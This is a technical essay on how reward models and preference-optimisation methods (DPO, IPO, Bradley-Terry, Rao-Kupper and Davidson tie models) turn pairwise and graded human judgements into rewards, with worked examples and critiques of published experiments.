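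Each squared-loss difference misses its target by 0.106. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* uses such misses to check the ranking, because they are large when preferences are circular. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A equally often, all the fitted scores are 0 and the fit explains none of the preferences. In this example, the misses account for 2% of the sum of squared labels even though nobody's preferences are circular. They come from the label scale and would vanish if the targets were the true log-odds.

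*Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) describes a least-squares ranking method that uses log-odds computed from observed win shares. It leaves out unanimous pairs, whose log-odds are infinite. Its formula also treats log-odds of 0 as missing, so it leaves out exactly even splits, which are good evidence that two items are equal.

### The average result against the others

When every pair has equal weight, the squared-loss scores have a simple formula based on Borda scores. A response's Borda score is its average probability of beating a response drawn at random from the whole set, counting a comparison with itself as 1/2. The Borda scores are 0.778 for A, 0.450 for B and 0.272 for C.

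To find the fitted scores, let r be a response's score and set the derivative of the loss with respect to r to zero. With K responses whose scores sum to zero, this gives

rᵢ = (1/K) × Σⱼ cᵢⱼ = 2bᵢ − 1,

where cᵢⱼ is the mean centred label for i against j and bᵢ is the Borda score of i. The fitted scores are therefore 0.556, −0.100 and −0.456. As *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* explains, the Borda count needs complete and balanced data, and least squares extends it to data with missing or uneven comparisons.

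When the data include more than two responses, the reward difference between any two also depends on how each compares with the others. With only A and B in the data, the squared loss gives a difference of 0.762. Adding C reduces it to 0.655, even though the labels comparing A and B are unchanged.

Azar and colleagues started from the Borda score, which is a response's average win rate against responses drawn from some sampling distribution. They wanted IPO to favour responses with high scores. If b is the score, the ideal loss is (Δ − (bᵢ − bⱼ))². But computing b for a response requires comparing it with many others, and a dataset may contain only one such comparison. Their practical loss therefore replaces bᵢ − bⱼ with the binary label y for i against j.

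For a single pair, the two targets differ. Proposition 3 of their paper proves that the average losses nevertheless differ only by a constant, provided that i and j are independent draws from the same distribution. Both losses contain the same Δ², so it is enough to compare the terms that multiply Δ by its target. Since Δ = rᵢ − rⱼ, the ideal loss gives

E[(rᵢ − rⱼ)(bᵢ − bⱼ)] = 2E[rb] − 2E[r]E[b] = E[(2b − 1)r],

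because the average win rate E[b] is 1/2. In the practical loss, averaging y over all opponents of i gives bᵢ, and averaging it over all opponents of j gives 1 − bⱼ. The corresponding term is therefore

E[(rᵢ − rⱼ)y] = E[rb] − E[r(1 − b)] = E[(2b − 1)r].

IPO thus estimates differences in Borda score without computing the scores themselves. For A, B and C, it gives differences of 0.328 and 0.178. These are half the differences from centred labels because IPO's target is half the centred label. With two responses and a unanimous preference, the win rates are 3/4 and 1/4, and their difference is IPO's usual target of 1/2.

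### The same order from cross-entropy

Cross-entropy also depends on each response's average result, but in a different way. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that i beats j. Setting the derivative of the total loss with respect to rᵢ to zero gives

Σⱼ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ.

Each response's average predicted win rate must equal its actual average win rate. For A, the predicted win rates against A, B and C are 0.5, 0.881 and 0.953. Their average is 0.778, which is A's Borda score.

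A response's predicted average win rate against the whole set rises with its fitted reward, following the same curve for every response. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for reward models trained on uniformly sampled pairs. They add a small penalty on squared rewards so that a minimum exists even when preferences are unanimous.

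The order is the same under both losses, but the spacing differs because the curve is not a straight line. In the example, the A–B difference is 2 times the B–C difference under cross-entropy and 1.84 times under squared loss. The spacing doesn't affect which response is best, but it matters for a policy that spreads probability over several responses.

### When some pairs are more common

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), which studies leaderboards that rank language models by users' votes, warns that Bradley-Terry and Borda rankings may differ if some pairs are compared more often than others. If we add a response D with a true reward of 3.5 and raters compare it only with C, D wins 97.1% of the time, so its mean centred label is 0.941. The squared loss puts D 0.941 above C and A 1.011 above C, so it wrongly ranks A over D. This happens because C is so weak that D's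 centred label barely reflects how good D is, while A also gets credit for beating B. Cross-entropy puts D 3.5 above C and correctly ranks it first.

This reversal requires an uneven pattern of pairs. If both responses in every pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, both losses rank responses by their average win rate against that distribution, even if some responses are much more common than others. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that IPO then keeps the correct order whenever preferences grow stronger along a ranking, as they do under Bradley-Terry.

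Under IPO, the size of the differences still depends on the sampling. The difference between A and B is 0.381 when C is very rare and 0.222 when nearly every response is C, because both A and B usually beat C. Under cross-entropy, it is 2 in both cases.

Cross-entropy loses this advantage if no set of scores matches the true preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards then depend on which responses the data contain, and Chen and colleagues prove the same for DPO. This dependence remains even with unlimited comparisons from the same source.

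### A disputed example with four actions

Azar and colleagues report a case in which DPO and IPO produce different winners. Each entry below is the probability that the action in the row beats the action in the column. The last column, added here, is the Borda score.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4975 |
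| Action 2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.3775 |
| Action 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |
| Action 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.6875 |

The paper reports that, with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, IPO picked action 4 while DPO picked action 1. It attributes DPO's choice to action 1's 99% win rate over action 2.

That explanation doesn't work if all pairs are equally common. Action 4 has the highest average preference probability, so it must also have the highest score under cross-entropy. Solving the equations gives it a score 0.851 higher than action 1's. DPO should then give action 4 more than 99.9% of the probability, and IPO should give it 78%. Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities doesn't support the explanation either, since action 4 still has a higher average than action 1 (0.824 versus 0.599).

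If both members of each pair come from the same distribution, sampling some actions more often than others can't make the two methods rank different actions first. For example, if action 2 made up more than 58% of the draws and the other three actions were equally common, action 1 would rank first under both methods.

Uneven pair counts could make the two losses rank different actions first. If raters compare actions 1 and 2 more than about 22 times as often as each of the other pairs, cross-entropy ranks action 1 first, while squared loss keeps action 4 narrowly ahead. An imbalance that large is unlikely to arise by accident in a big sample. Other possible explanations are a small sample, which could produce both uneven counts and misleading win rates, unfinished training, or a coding error. Azar and colleagues don't say how they sampled the pairs in this experiment, and they didn't release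 their code. The example therefore isn't good evidence that the two losses favour different actions when data are plentiful and balanced.

### DPO and IPO as voting rules

Adding a rater can affect two training methods differently even if both rank the responses in the same order. In *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) treat a training method as a rule that takes people's rankings and a reference policy and returns a new policy. They leave out generalisation, in which training on one response changes the probability of similar ones, so any odd behaviour comes from how the method combines the rankings.

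When everyone ranks all the responses, IPO implements a rule called proportional Borda. This rule multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(ηB), where B is the number of pairwise votes the response wins. Here η is a constant, not the expected label, and in IPO it equals 1/(βmn) for m responses and n people. DPO instead multiplies the reference probability by the Bradley-Terry strength raised to the power 1/β. Under either rule, moving a response up in someone's ranking never reduces its probability.

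Under proportional Borda with η fixed, a new panel member who ranks a response first can't reduce its probability, but under DPO they can. Suppose 20 people rank A, B and C. Nine choose A > B > C, ten choose B > A > C, and one chooses C > A > B. A and B tie, and each beats C by 19 votes to 1, so cross-entropy puts both 2.944 above C. If a new person then chooses A > C > B, the difference between A and C falls to 2.652.

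The newcomer also ranked C above B, doubling C's wins over B from one to two. When a response rarely wins, one extra win raises its log-odds a lot. With β = 0.1, the policy's odds of producing A instead of C fall by a factor of 19. If the reference policy favours C strongly enough, A's overall probability also falls.

IPO is still slightly affected, because its η shrinks as people join. In the same example, the difference in Borda score between A and C falls from 0.450 to 0.444. With β = 0.1, this reduces the odds by only 5%. Holliday and colleagues propose a variant of IPO that avoids the problem by keeping η fixed.

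They also looked for such cases in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset with 1,399 prompts, four responses per prompt and about 17 people ranking each set of responses. They took reference probabilities from real base models, including Mistral-Nemo. In one case with β = 0.1, a response's probability under DPO fell from 0.87 to 0.27 when they added a person who ranked it first. In another, a response's probability rose from 0.07 to over 0.99 when they added a person who ranked it last.

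Among prompts where removing one person could change a probability by at least 0.01, 14% to 20% contained a wrong-way change of that size at β = 0.1. Nearly all of these cases reappeared when the models were trained with DPO. But the reference models often gave nearly all their probability to one of the four responses, and with a uniform reference the effect was negligible. The risk is therefore mainly in combining a small panel with a reference policy that strongly favors one response.

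### Raters who differ in ways the model can't see

Siththaranjan and colleagues study judgements that depend on "hidden context", which is information the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the rater is. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather read something else, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to responses that leave the grant out.

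Suppose mentioning the grant makes 80% of users each lose 1 unit of value and 20% each gain 10. The mention raises the average value per user by 1.2 units, but only 20% of users prefer the response that includes it. That response's reward difference is −1.386 under cross-entropy and −0.6 under squared loss with centred labels, so both losses give it the lower reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Comparisons give the right order under some conditions, for example when the hidden part of each response's value is drawn independently from the same normal distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that least squares recovers average value if the labels measure value itself. This applies to ratings such as the sums of money that Whitfill and Slocum collected, but not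 to centred choices.

The hidden information can also be which question the raters answered. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, some raters chose the more helpful response and others chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part of the dataset and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers.

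| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

They then trained a model on the combined data to predict a range of possible scores for each response, and ranked responses by a score near the bottom of that range. This method ranked the harmful answer higher in 13.4% of cases and was 66.2% accurate on helpfulness. The improvement came from representing disagreement explicitly, which neither loss does when each response has only one score.

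### Reward units in policy training

Changing the loss while keeping β alters the balance between reward and penalty, and the formula for the best policy shows by how much. RLHF maximises the average reward minus β times the policy's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference policy. Azar and colleagues include a short proof that the best policy is

π(response) ∝ π_ref(response) × exp(reward/β).

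The proof divides the objective by β and rearranges it into a constant minus the divergence between π and this formula. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two match. Azar and colleagues also prove that, if the loss has a minimum, fitting a reward model by cross-entropy and then finding the best policy gives the same result as DPO, even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong.

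For two responses, training multiplies the reference policy's odds by exp(Δ/β). At η = 0.8, cross-entropy gives Δ = 1.386 and centred labels give Δ = 0.6. With the same data and the same penalty (β = 0.5), the odds grow by a factor of exp(2.773) = 16 under cross-entropy and exp(1.2) = 3.3 with centred labels. If the reference policy produces the two responses equally often, the preferred one ends up with 94% of their combined probability under cross-entropy and 77% with centred labels.

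Anyone who changes the loss therefore has to retune β. Reducing β to 0.216 for centred labels restores the factor of 16 at η = 0.8, but doesn't match the factors for other preferences.

| η | Cross-entropy, β = 0.5 | Centred labels, β = 0.5 | Centred labels, β = 0.216 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.25 | 1.49 | 2.52 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 3.3 | 16 |
| 0.99 | 9,801 | 7.1 | 93 |

Rescaling the rewards to a fixed standard deviation, as Christiano and colleagues did, removes much of the difference in units. In the example with true rewards of 3, 1 and 0, the A–B difference becomes 1.60 standard deviations under cross-entropy and 1.56 under squared loss. The policies will still differ most where preferences are strongest. If an experiment compares two losses at the same β without rescaling, its results partly reflect the strength of the penalty. Tuning β separately for each loss gives a fairer comparison.

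The strength of the penalty matters even more when each trained policy supplies the responses for the next round of comparisons. Chen and colleagues simulated repeated rounds of IPO on sets of four responses, using preferences derived from the ratings in NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset. The preferences followed a consistent order in 4,924 sets and contained a cycle in 118. Weakening the penalty, sampling more heavily from the current policy, or moving the reference towards the current policy after each round pushed the policy towards a single response in the ordered sets and made it oscillate more in the cyclic ones. The simulations computed each update from a formula instead of training a language model, so they show the effects of feedback between rounds without errors from training.

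## Ties as half wins and as a separate outcome

A dataset can record a tie as y = 1/2, which gives each response half a win, or as a third outcome with its own probability. The two treatments can produce quite different reward differences from the same votes, and the better choice depends on what the raters meant by a tie.

### What raters mean by a tie

A rater may declare a tie because the two responses seem equally good, because both seem bad, or because the rater cannot tell which is better. Sometimes a dataset contains a tie that no rater declared, because its raters split evenly.

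Under cross-entropy, a label of 1/2 means that a randomly chosen rater, if forced to choose, would pick each response half the time. This describes an even split exactly. It also describes two equally good responses if people forced to choose would pick at random. It is less suitable for a rater who can't tell which response is better. Suppose a layperson declares a tie between two mathematical proofs, one of which contains an error. If 99% of mathematicians would pick the correct proof, the tie is evidence only about the rater. A verdict that both responses are bad concerns the level of their scores, which comparisons can't determine, and one response may still be much better than the other.

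Storing ties as 1/2 goes back at least to Christiano and colleagues in 2017. OpenAI used labels of 50% for ties when training the reward model for WebGPT, a 2021 system that answered questions by searching the web. Half wins are still common. In *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025), Ding, Thomson and colleagues used them to rank research proposals with a Bradley-Terry model. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) counts ties as half wins in its Bradley-Terry rankings, but also fits a model that treats them as a separate outcome.

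### The losses at one half

With y = 1/2, the cross-entropy is

−½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ) = log(exp(Δ/2) + exp(−Δ/2)).

Near Δ = 0, the loss on a tie is approximately log 2 + Δ²/8, so it acts like a weak squared loss that pulls the two rewards together. For large differences, it is close to |Δ|/2 and grows only linearly.

For a tie, the target of the squared losses is 0, because logit(1/2) and the centred label are both 0. The loss is therefore Δ², however large Δ is.

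| Δ | Cross-entropy minus log 2 | Gradient | Squared loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.120 | 0.231 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.434 | 0.381 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 2.309 | 0.498 | 36 | 12 |

Under cross-entropy, the gradient from a tie never exceeds 1/2, so a mistaken tie on a very unequal pair does limited damage to the network as a whole, but it still has a large effect on that pair. At Δ = 6, a win for the better response has a gradient of only −0.0025, so it takes about 200 wins to balance one tie. Geometric averaging avoids this effect by giving ties no gradient.

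### The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models

Two extensions of the Bradley-Terry model give ties their own probability. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe where each came from. Rao and Kupper (1967) supposed that a judge can't detect very small differences, and declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold α. Their model is

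P(first wins) = σ(Δ − α),

P(second wins) = σ(−Δ − α),

and a tie has the remaining probability. When α = 0 there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Many papers use θ = exp(α) instead of α. Two equally good responses tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), which is 1/2 when θ = 3.

Davidson (1970) started from Luce's choice axiom, which requires the ratio of the two win probabilities to equal the ratio of the two strengths. He then made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the win probabilities. With a tie parameter ν, the three outcomes have probabilities in the proportions

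first wins : tie : second wins = exp(Δ/2) : ν : exp(−Δ/2).

Equal responses tie with probability ν/(ν + 2), which is 1/3 when ν = 1 and 1/2 when ν = 2. Chen, Yang and colleagues write the middle term as 2ν, so their ν is half the ν used here.

Davidson's model is equivalent to a two-step decision. The rater first decides whether to name a winner, which is more likely the further Δ is from zero. If they do, they pick the first response with probability σ(Δ). Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, build a similar two-step model of how a language model explains the difference between two texts. When the explanation doesn't mention a feature, they treat this as evidence that the texts score alike on it.

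Under Davidson's model, the votes that name a winner have log-odds of exactly Δ because the second step is an ordinary Bradley-Terry choice. Their log-odds are larger than Δ under Rao-Kupper because the threshold removes a greater proportion of the weaker response's wins.

### The same votes under three treatments

In Davidson's model with a true Δ of 2 and ν = 1, the probabilities of a win, tie and loss for the first response are proportional to 2.718, 1 and 0.368, which sum to 4.086. The first response therefore wins 66.5% of the time, ties 24.5% and loses 9.0%. The table compares this case with a Rao-Kupper model that has the same Δ and nearly the same share of ties.

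| | Davidson, ν = 1 | Rao-Kupper, θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First wins | 0.665 | 0.711 |
| Tie | 0.245 | 0.246 |
| Second wins | 0.090 | 0.043 |
| Δ from cross-entropy, ties dropped | 2.00 | 2.80 |
| Δ from cross-entropy, ties as half wins | 1.31 | 1.61 |
| Δ from squared loss on centred labels | 0.575 | 0.668 |

In the Davidson column, dropping the ties gives log-odds of log(0.665/0.090) = 2. Counting each tie as half a win gives an average label of 0.665 + 0.245/2 = 0.788, whose log-odds are 1.31. The centred labels are 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, so their average is 0.665 − 0.090 = 0.575.

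Dropping ties recovers the true difference under Davidson's model but overstates it by 40% under Rao-Kupper. Counting ties as half wins understates it under both. Recovering the true value of 2 in both columns would require the exact likelihood of the right model, and it's hard to tell from one pair which model is right. By changing Δ and its tie parameter, either model can reproduce any single set of win, tie and loss rates in which equal responses would sometimes tie, so only the pattern across many pairs can distinguish them.

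The effect of half wins on larger differences also depends on the model. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derive the result for Rao-Kupper. When Δ is positive, half wins reduce it by

log[(1 + θ² + 2θ exp(−Δ)) / (2θ + (1 + θ²) exp(−Δ))].

This reduction never exceeds log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.511 when θ = 3. Under Davidson's model, the reduction has no upper bound. When ν = 1, true differences of 1, 2 and 4 become 0.664, 1.311 and 2.519, so the reduction grows from 0.336 to 1.481.

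Liu, Ge and Zhu call this shrinkage a bias, and argue that it affects even datasets with no ties. They assume that raters who would have declared a tie pick at random when forced to choose, so on average forced choices already count ties as half wins. The fitted Δ is then smaller than the reward difference in the Rao-Kupper model, but it still predicts forced choices correctly. The shrinkage is therefore an error only if the reward is supposed to represent the Rao-Kupper difference.

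### When half wins halve every difference

Under Davidson's model, the odds computed from half wins are

(exp(Δ/2) + ν/2) / (exp(−Δ/2) + ν/2).

If ν = 2, both added terms are 1. The numerator is then exp(Δ/2) times the denominator, exp(−Δ/2) + 1, so the odds are exp(Δ/2) and the fitted difference is exactly Δ/2 for every pair. Counting ties as half wins therefore only halves the scale of the rewards, and the differences still add along a chain of comparisons.

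When ν = 2, the first response wins with probability σ(Δ/2)², and the two responses tie with probability 2σ(Δ/2)σ(−Δ/2). Two independent raters would produce the same probabilities if each chose by the Bradley-Terry model with a reward difference of Δ/2 and the dataset recorded a tie whenever they disagreed.

Suppose 80% of people prefer the first response. Two independent raters both choose it 64% of the time, split 32% of the time and both reject it 4% of the time. Counting each split as half a win gives 0.8 and Δ = 1.386, the correct log-odds for one person. Dropping the splits gives log(0.64/0.04) = 2.773, twice the correct value. Half wins are therefore correct when a tie means the raters disagreed, but dropping ties gives the right Δ when a tie is a separate decision not to name a winner, as in Davidson's two steps.

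The equivalence also holds for each individual loss. At ν = 2, the negative log-likelihood is −2 log σ(Δ/2) for a win and −log σ(Δ/2) − log σ(−Δ/2) − log 2 for a tie. Apart from the constant −log 2 for the tie, each is twice the cross-entropy at Δ/2, with y = 1 for the win and y = 1/2 for the tie.

In practice, the treatment of ties may affect the scale of the scores more than their order. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 45,900 expert comparisons of Chinese paintings, with ties allowed. They turned these into scores with Davidson's model and with Elo, a rating system that normally counts a tie as half a win. They anchored both sets of scores to a few paintings whose numerical ratings the experts agreed on. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.995, and the scores differed by 0.157 on average on a scale from 1 to 5. Without the anchors, the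 average difference rose to 0.282. Elo differs from Davidson's model in other ways, so ties may explain only part of this difference.

### Training policies on ties

Chen, Yang and colleagues added both tie models to DPO and tested them on translation and summarisation. For Chinese to English, they generated 32 translations of each sentence with the language model BLOOMZ-mt-7b and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They treated the highest- and lowest-scoring translations of each sentence as a clear preference pair and the two with the closest scores as a tie. They repeated the procedure on a smaller French to English dataset. For each Reddit post in the summarisation task, they counted the pair of summaries with the smallest reward difference under an earlier DPO model as the tie.

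Adding tied pairs made ordinary DPO worse on all three tasks at nearly every distance from the reference policy. The two DPO variants that model ties, trained on the same pairs, performed about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the reference policy. The table shows the reward differences for held-out Chinese-to-English translations when β = 0.1.

| Training | Average Δ on clear pairs | Standard deviation of Δ on tied pairs |
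|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 | 2.0 |

DPO trained only on clear pairs gave large reward differences, in either direction, to translations of nearly equal quality. Training on ties largely fixed this. The tie models were also better at distinguishing clear pairs from tied ones. When pairs were classified using the Rao-Kupper probabilities, the Rao-Kupper policy was right 73.1% of the time, compared with 60.1% for DPO trained on clear pairs and 67.0% for DPO trained on both clear and tied pairs.

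However, ordinary DPO never received a label of 1/2 in these experiments. Chen, Yang and colleagues labelled each tied pair as a win for the translation with the slightly higher score. They also set the tie parameters so that equal responses tie half the time, which is ν = 2 in Davidson's model as written above. At that setting, as the identity in the last section shows, their Davidson loss is twice the ordinary DPO loss with half the β and a label of 1/2 for ties. The results therefore support labelling near-ties as ties instead of wins, but they don't show that an explicit tie model is better than half wins, because the Davidson loss, one of the two successful methods, is equivalent to training with half wins at this setting.

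Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, made a similar comparison using the Rao-Kupper model. Their method, Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization, sets α = 0.5, which gives two equally good responses a 24% chance of a tie. They took 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored the responses, and counted equal scores as ties. Ordinary DPO treated one of the tied responses as the winner. The table gives Mistral-7B's scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 Turbo marked out of 10, and its average accuracy on six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

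| Share of ties in training | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, TODO | Six tests, DPO | Six tests, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 66.2% | 71.0% |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 70.8% | 71.2% |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 65.6% | 67.4% |

TODO did better in every row, but its largest gains came when the training data contained no ties. In that case, the methods differ only in the threshold. TODO's loss for a win is −log σ(Δ − 0.5), so it needs a larger reward difference than DPO to reach the same loss. Replacing clear pairs with ties lowered the MT-Bench scores under both methods. Under DPO, the average on the six tests rose and fell by about five points, so the smaller gaps between the methods are weak evidence.

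Results on human votes were more favourable to ties. Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two anonymous chatbots. Making 17% of the training pairs ties raised TODO's accuracy on test pairs from 76.8% to 78.5% and lowered DPO's from 77.5% to 76.3%. With Llama 3-8B on UltraFeedback, TODO's best MT-Bench score was 6.91 with 20% ties, compared with 6.74 without any. Again, none of the methods compared used cross-entropy with ties labelled 1/2.

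Liu, Ge and Zhu ran three experiments with the Rao-Kupper model. In the first, they generated rewards at random and simulated the choices, so they knew the true reward differences. A reward model that treated ties as a separate outcome had a smaller average error than a Bradley-Terry model trained on randomly broken ties, by 0.021 when θ = 2 and by 0.035 when θ = 10.

In the second, they tried to undo the shrinkage in HH-RLHF, which contains no ties. For the small Pythia-160M, accuracy on test pairs rose from 53.3% under DPO to 60.4% with θ = 5. For Pythia-2.8B, the corrected model won 55.8% of decided comparisons with Llama 3 70B as the judge and 53.7% with Qwen2-72B.

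These gains can't come from removing the bias, because the published algorithm applies the correction in the wrong direction. It computes the larger difference that the Rao-Kupper model implies and puts that into the ordinary cross-entropy. Training then fits this larger difference to the votes, so the network's own Δ ends up smaller than it would without the correction. With θ = 5 and a true difference of 2, forced choices have log-odds of 1.30, and the network trained with the correction would settle at 0.78. The method may still help by changing how strongly each pair affects training.

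For the third experiment, they asked the same two language models to find ties in HH-RLHF. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama marked 847 as ties and Qwen marked 3,553. Liu, Ge and Zhu then trained Pythia-2.8B on samples with different shares of ties. The version with a tie model won more often against DPO as the share rose, and won well over half the time when every pair was a tie. But a policy trained only on ties starts equal to the reference policy, so every Δ is already 0, every gradient is zero, and training doesn't change it. Its wins therefore mean that DPO made the starting model worse by learning arbitrary winners.

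### Draws in public chatbot comparisons

Since April 2023, Chatbot Arena has let voters choose "tie" or "both are bad" instead of naming a winner. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that 18.7% of votes up to August 2024 were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". In 1.26 million votes between pairs of models that had not changed, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed flat. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner didn't change.

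Storing both verdicts as 1/2 would therefore make two unchanged models appear to converge. Suppose 64% of all votes name a winner, and the stronger model wins two thirds of those. With half wins, Δ is 0.433. If voters' standards then rise and another 14% of all votes become "both are bad", roughly the change during 2024, Δ falls to 0.336. If the undecided votes are excluded, Δ is 0.693 both before and after. Representing "both are bad" votes well requires a model of absolute quality, rather than half a win for each side.

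Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, question whether draws of any kind show that two models are equal. In their three datasets of votes on text, search and image chatbots, 30% to 40% of the outcomes were draws. They took the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. Skipping the update after a draw improved the accuracy of these predictions, which included draws, by a relative 0.5% to 3.0%, depending on the rating system. Skipping the same number of updates at random didn't help.

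A question's difficulty and subjectivity predicted draws better than the gap between the two models' ratings did. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 questions on both traits from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The rating gap made almost no difference, except that draws were 4% to 11% less likely among the tenth of votes with the largest gaps.

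That last finding fits Davidson's model better than it seems. With ν = 1, the model predicts 33.3% ties when Δ = 0 and 30.7% when Δ = 1, a relative fall of only 8%, even though the stronger model would win 73% of the decided votes at Δ = 1. Ties become rare only when Δ is much larger.

The result also matters less for reward models than for leaderboards. A leaderboard gives each chatbot one score for all questions, while a reward model scores each response to each prompt. If two chatbots both answer an easy question correctly, the draw is weak evidence that they are equally capable but good evidence that these two responses are equally good, so Δ = 0 may be exactly right for a reward model.

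One tie parameter may not fit all pairs, however. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that two versions of the same model tied in 44% of their comparisons on Chatbot Arena, counting both kinds of undecided vote, while unrelated models tied in 35%. The decided votes between versions were also more one-sided than the Bradley-Terry scores implied. People apparently either see no difference between near-copies or agree on which is better.

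The measured size of this second effect depended on how draws were treated. The log-odds between versions were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied when draws were dropped, 1.21 times under Davidson's model, and 1.19 times when draws counted as half wins. The extra draws pull the fitted difference towards zero and partly hide how one-sided the decided votes are. Bakshi and colleagues' best corrections predicted new votes slightly better than the standard scores did, mostly because they predicted draws better. The corrections barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

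### Whether to discard ties

Developers often leave out close pairs. Chen, Yang and colleagues note that the Llama 3 team discarded pairs of similar responses before running DPO, and that the Qwen2 team chose only the most and least preferred of several responses. Leaving out close pairs makes sense because a tie may mean several things, a dataset may require the developer to name an arbitrary winner, and the remaining votes still have the right log-odds under Davidson's model.

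Rao and Kupper objected that discarding ties wastes information, and the amount wasted depends on the pair. In Davidson's model with Δ = 2 and a known ν of 1, discarding ties loses 25% of the statistical information about Δ, so it takes about a third more comparisons to reach the same precision. When Δ = 0, discarding ties loses no information, because a tie then gives no information about which response is slightly better.

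The more serious problem is that the remaining votes may be unrepresentative. Suppose 1,000 people compare two responses, and 980 declare a tie, 15 choose the first and five choose the second. Dropping the ties gives Δ = log 3 = 1.099, the same as if the first response had won 75% of the comparisons with no ties. Counting each tie as half a win for each response gives 0.020. Davidson's model gives 0.030 if ν is 1 for every pair, but 1.099 if ν can vary freely, since a ν of 113 would account for all the ties. Discarding ties assumes that they are unrelated to how good the responses are. For a policy that will choose between these two responses, a difference near zero is much more sensible.

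A similar failure occurred in practice in Chen, Yang and colleagues' translation results, where models trained with DPO without close pairs became very confident about such pairs. Including a modest share of genuine ties in training would probably prevent most of this overconfidence, as it did in Liu, Pan and colleagues' experiment with simulated labels.

For a reward model trained with cross-entropy, 1/2 is a reasonable label when raters judged the responses equal or split evenly. Developers should leave out "both are bad" verdicts and pairs the rater couldn't judge, because neither shows that the difference is small. They can do this only if the annotation form offers these as separate answers.

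## Graded labels and learned thresholds

The losses in the earlier sections need a number, so developers must convert grades such as "slightly better" into numbers. They have mostly chosen these values by hand, in one of four ways. The alternative is to learn the thresholds between grades from the data.

### Four ways to use a grade

Suppose raters can grade either response as slightly better (k = 1), better (k = 2) or much better (k = 3). The table shows the loss for a grade k in favour of the first response, and the Δ that each loss fits to two panels of ten raters. In the mixed panel, six raters find the first response slightly better, two find it much better, and two find the second response slightly better. In the unanimous panel, all ten find the first response slightly better. The fixed probabilities p are 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.95 for "much better".

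| Treatment | Loss | Δ, mixed panel | Δ, unanimous panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade ignored | −log σ(Δ) | 1.39 | no finite value |
| Fixed probability | −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ) | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Margin | −log σ(Δ − k) | 2.80 | no finite value |
| Weight | −k log σ(Δ) | 1.79 | no finite value |
| Squared error | (Δ − k)² | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Assigning each grade a fixed probability assumes that the grade corresponds to a known share of people who would prefer the response. Afsharrad and colleagues give the example of 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 for four grades from "negligibly better" to "significantly better". This is Liu, Pan and colleagues' unbiasedness assumption with specific probabilities, which training can't correct if they are wrong. In the mixed panel, 80% of raters chose the first response, but the average label is only 0.69.

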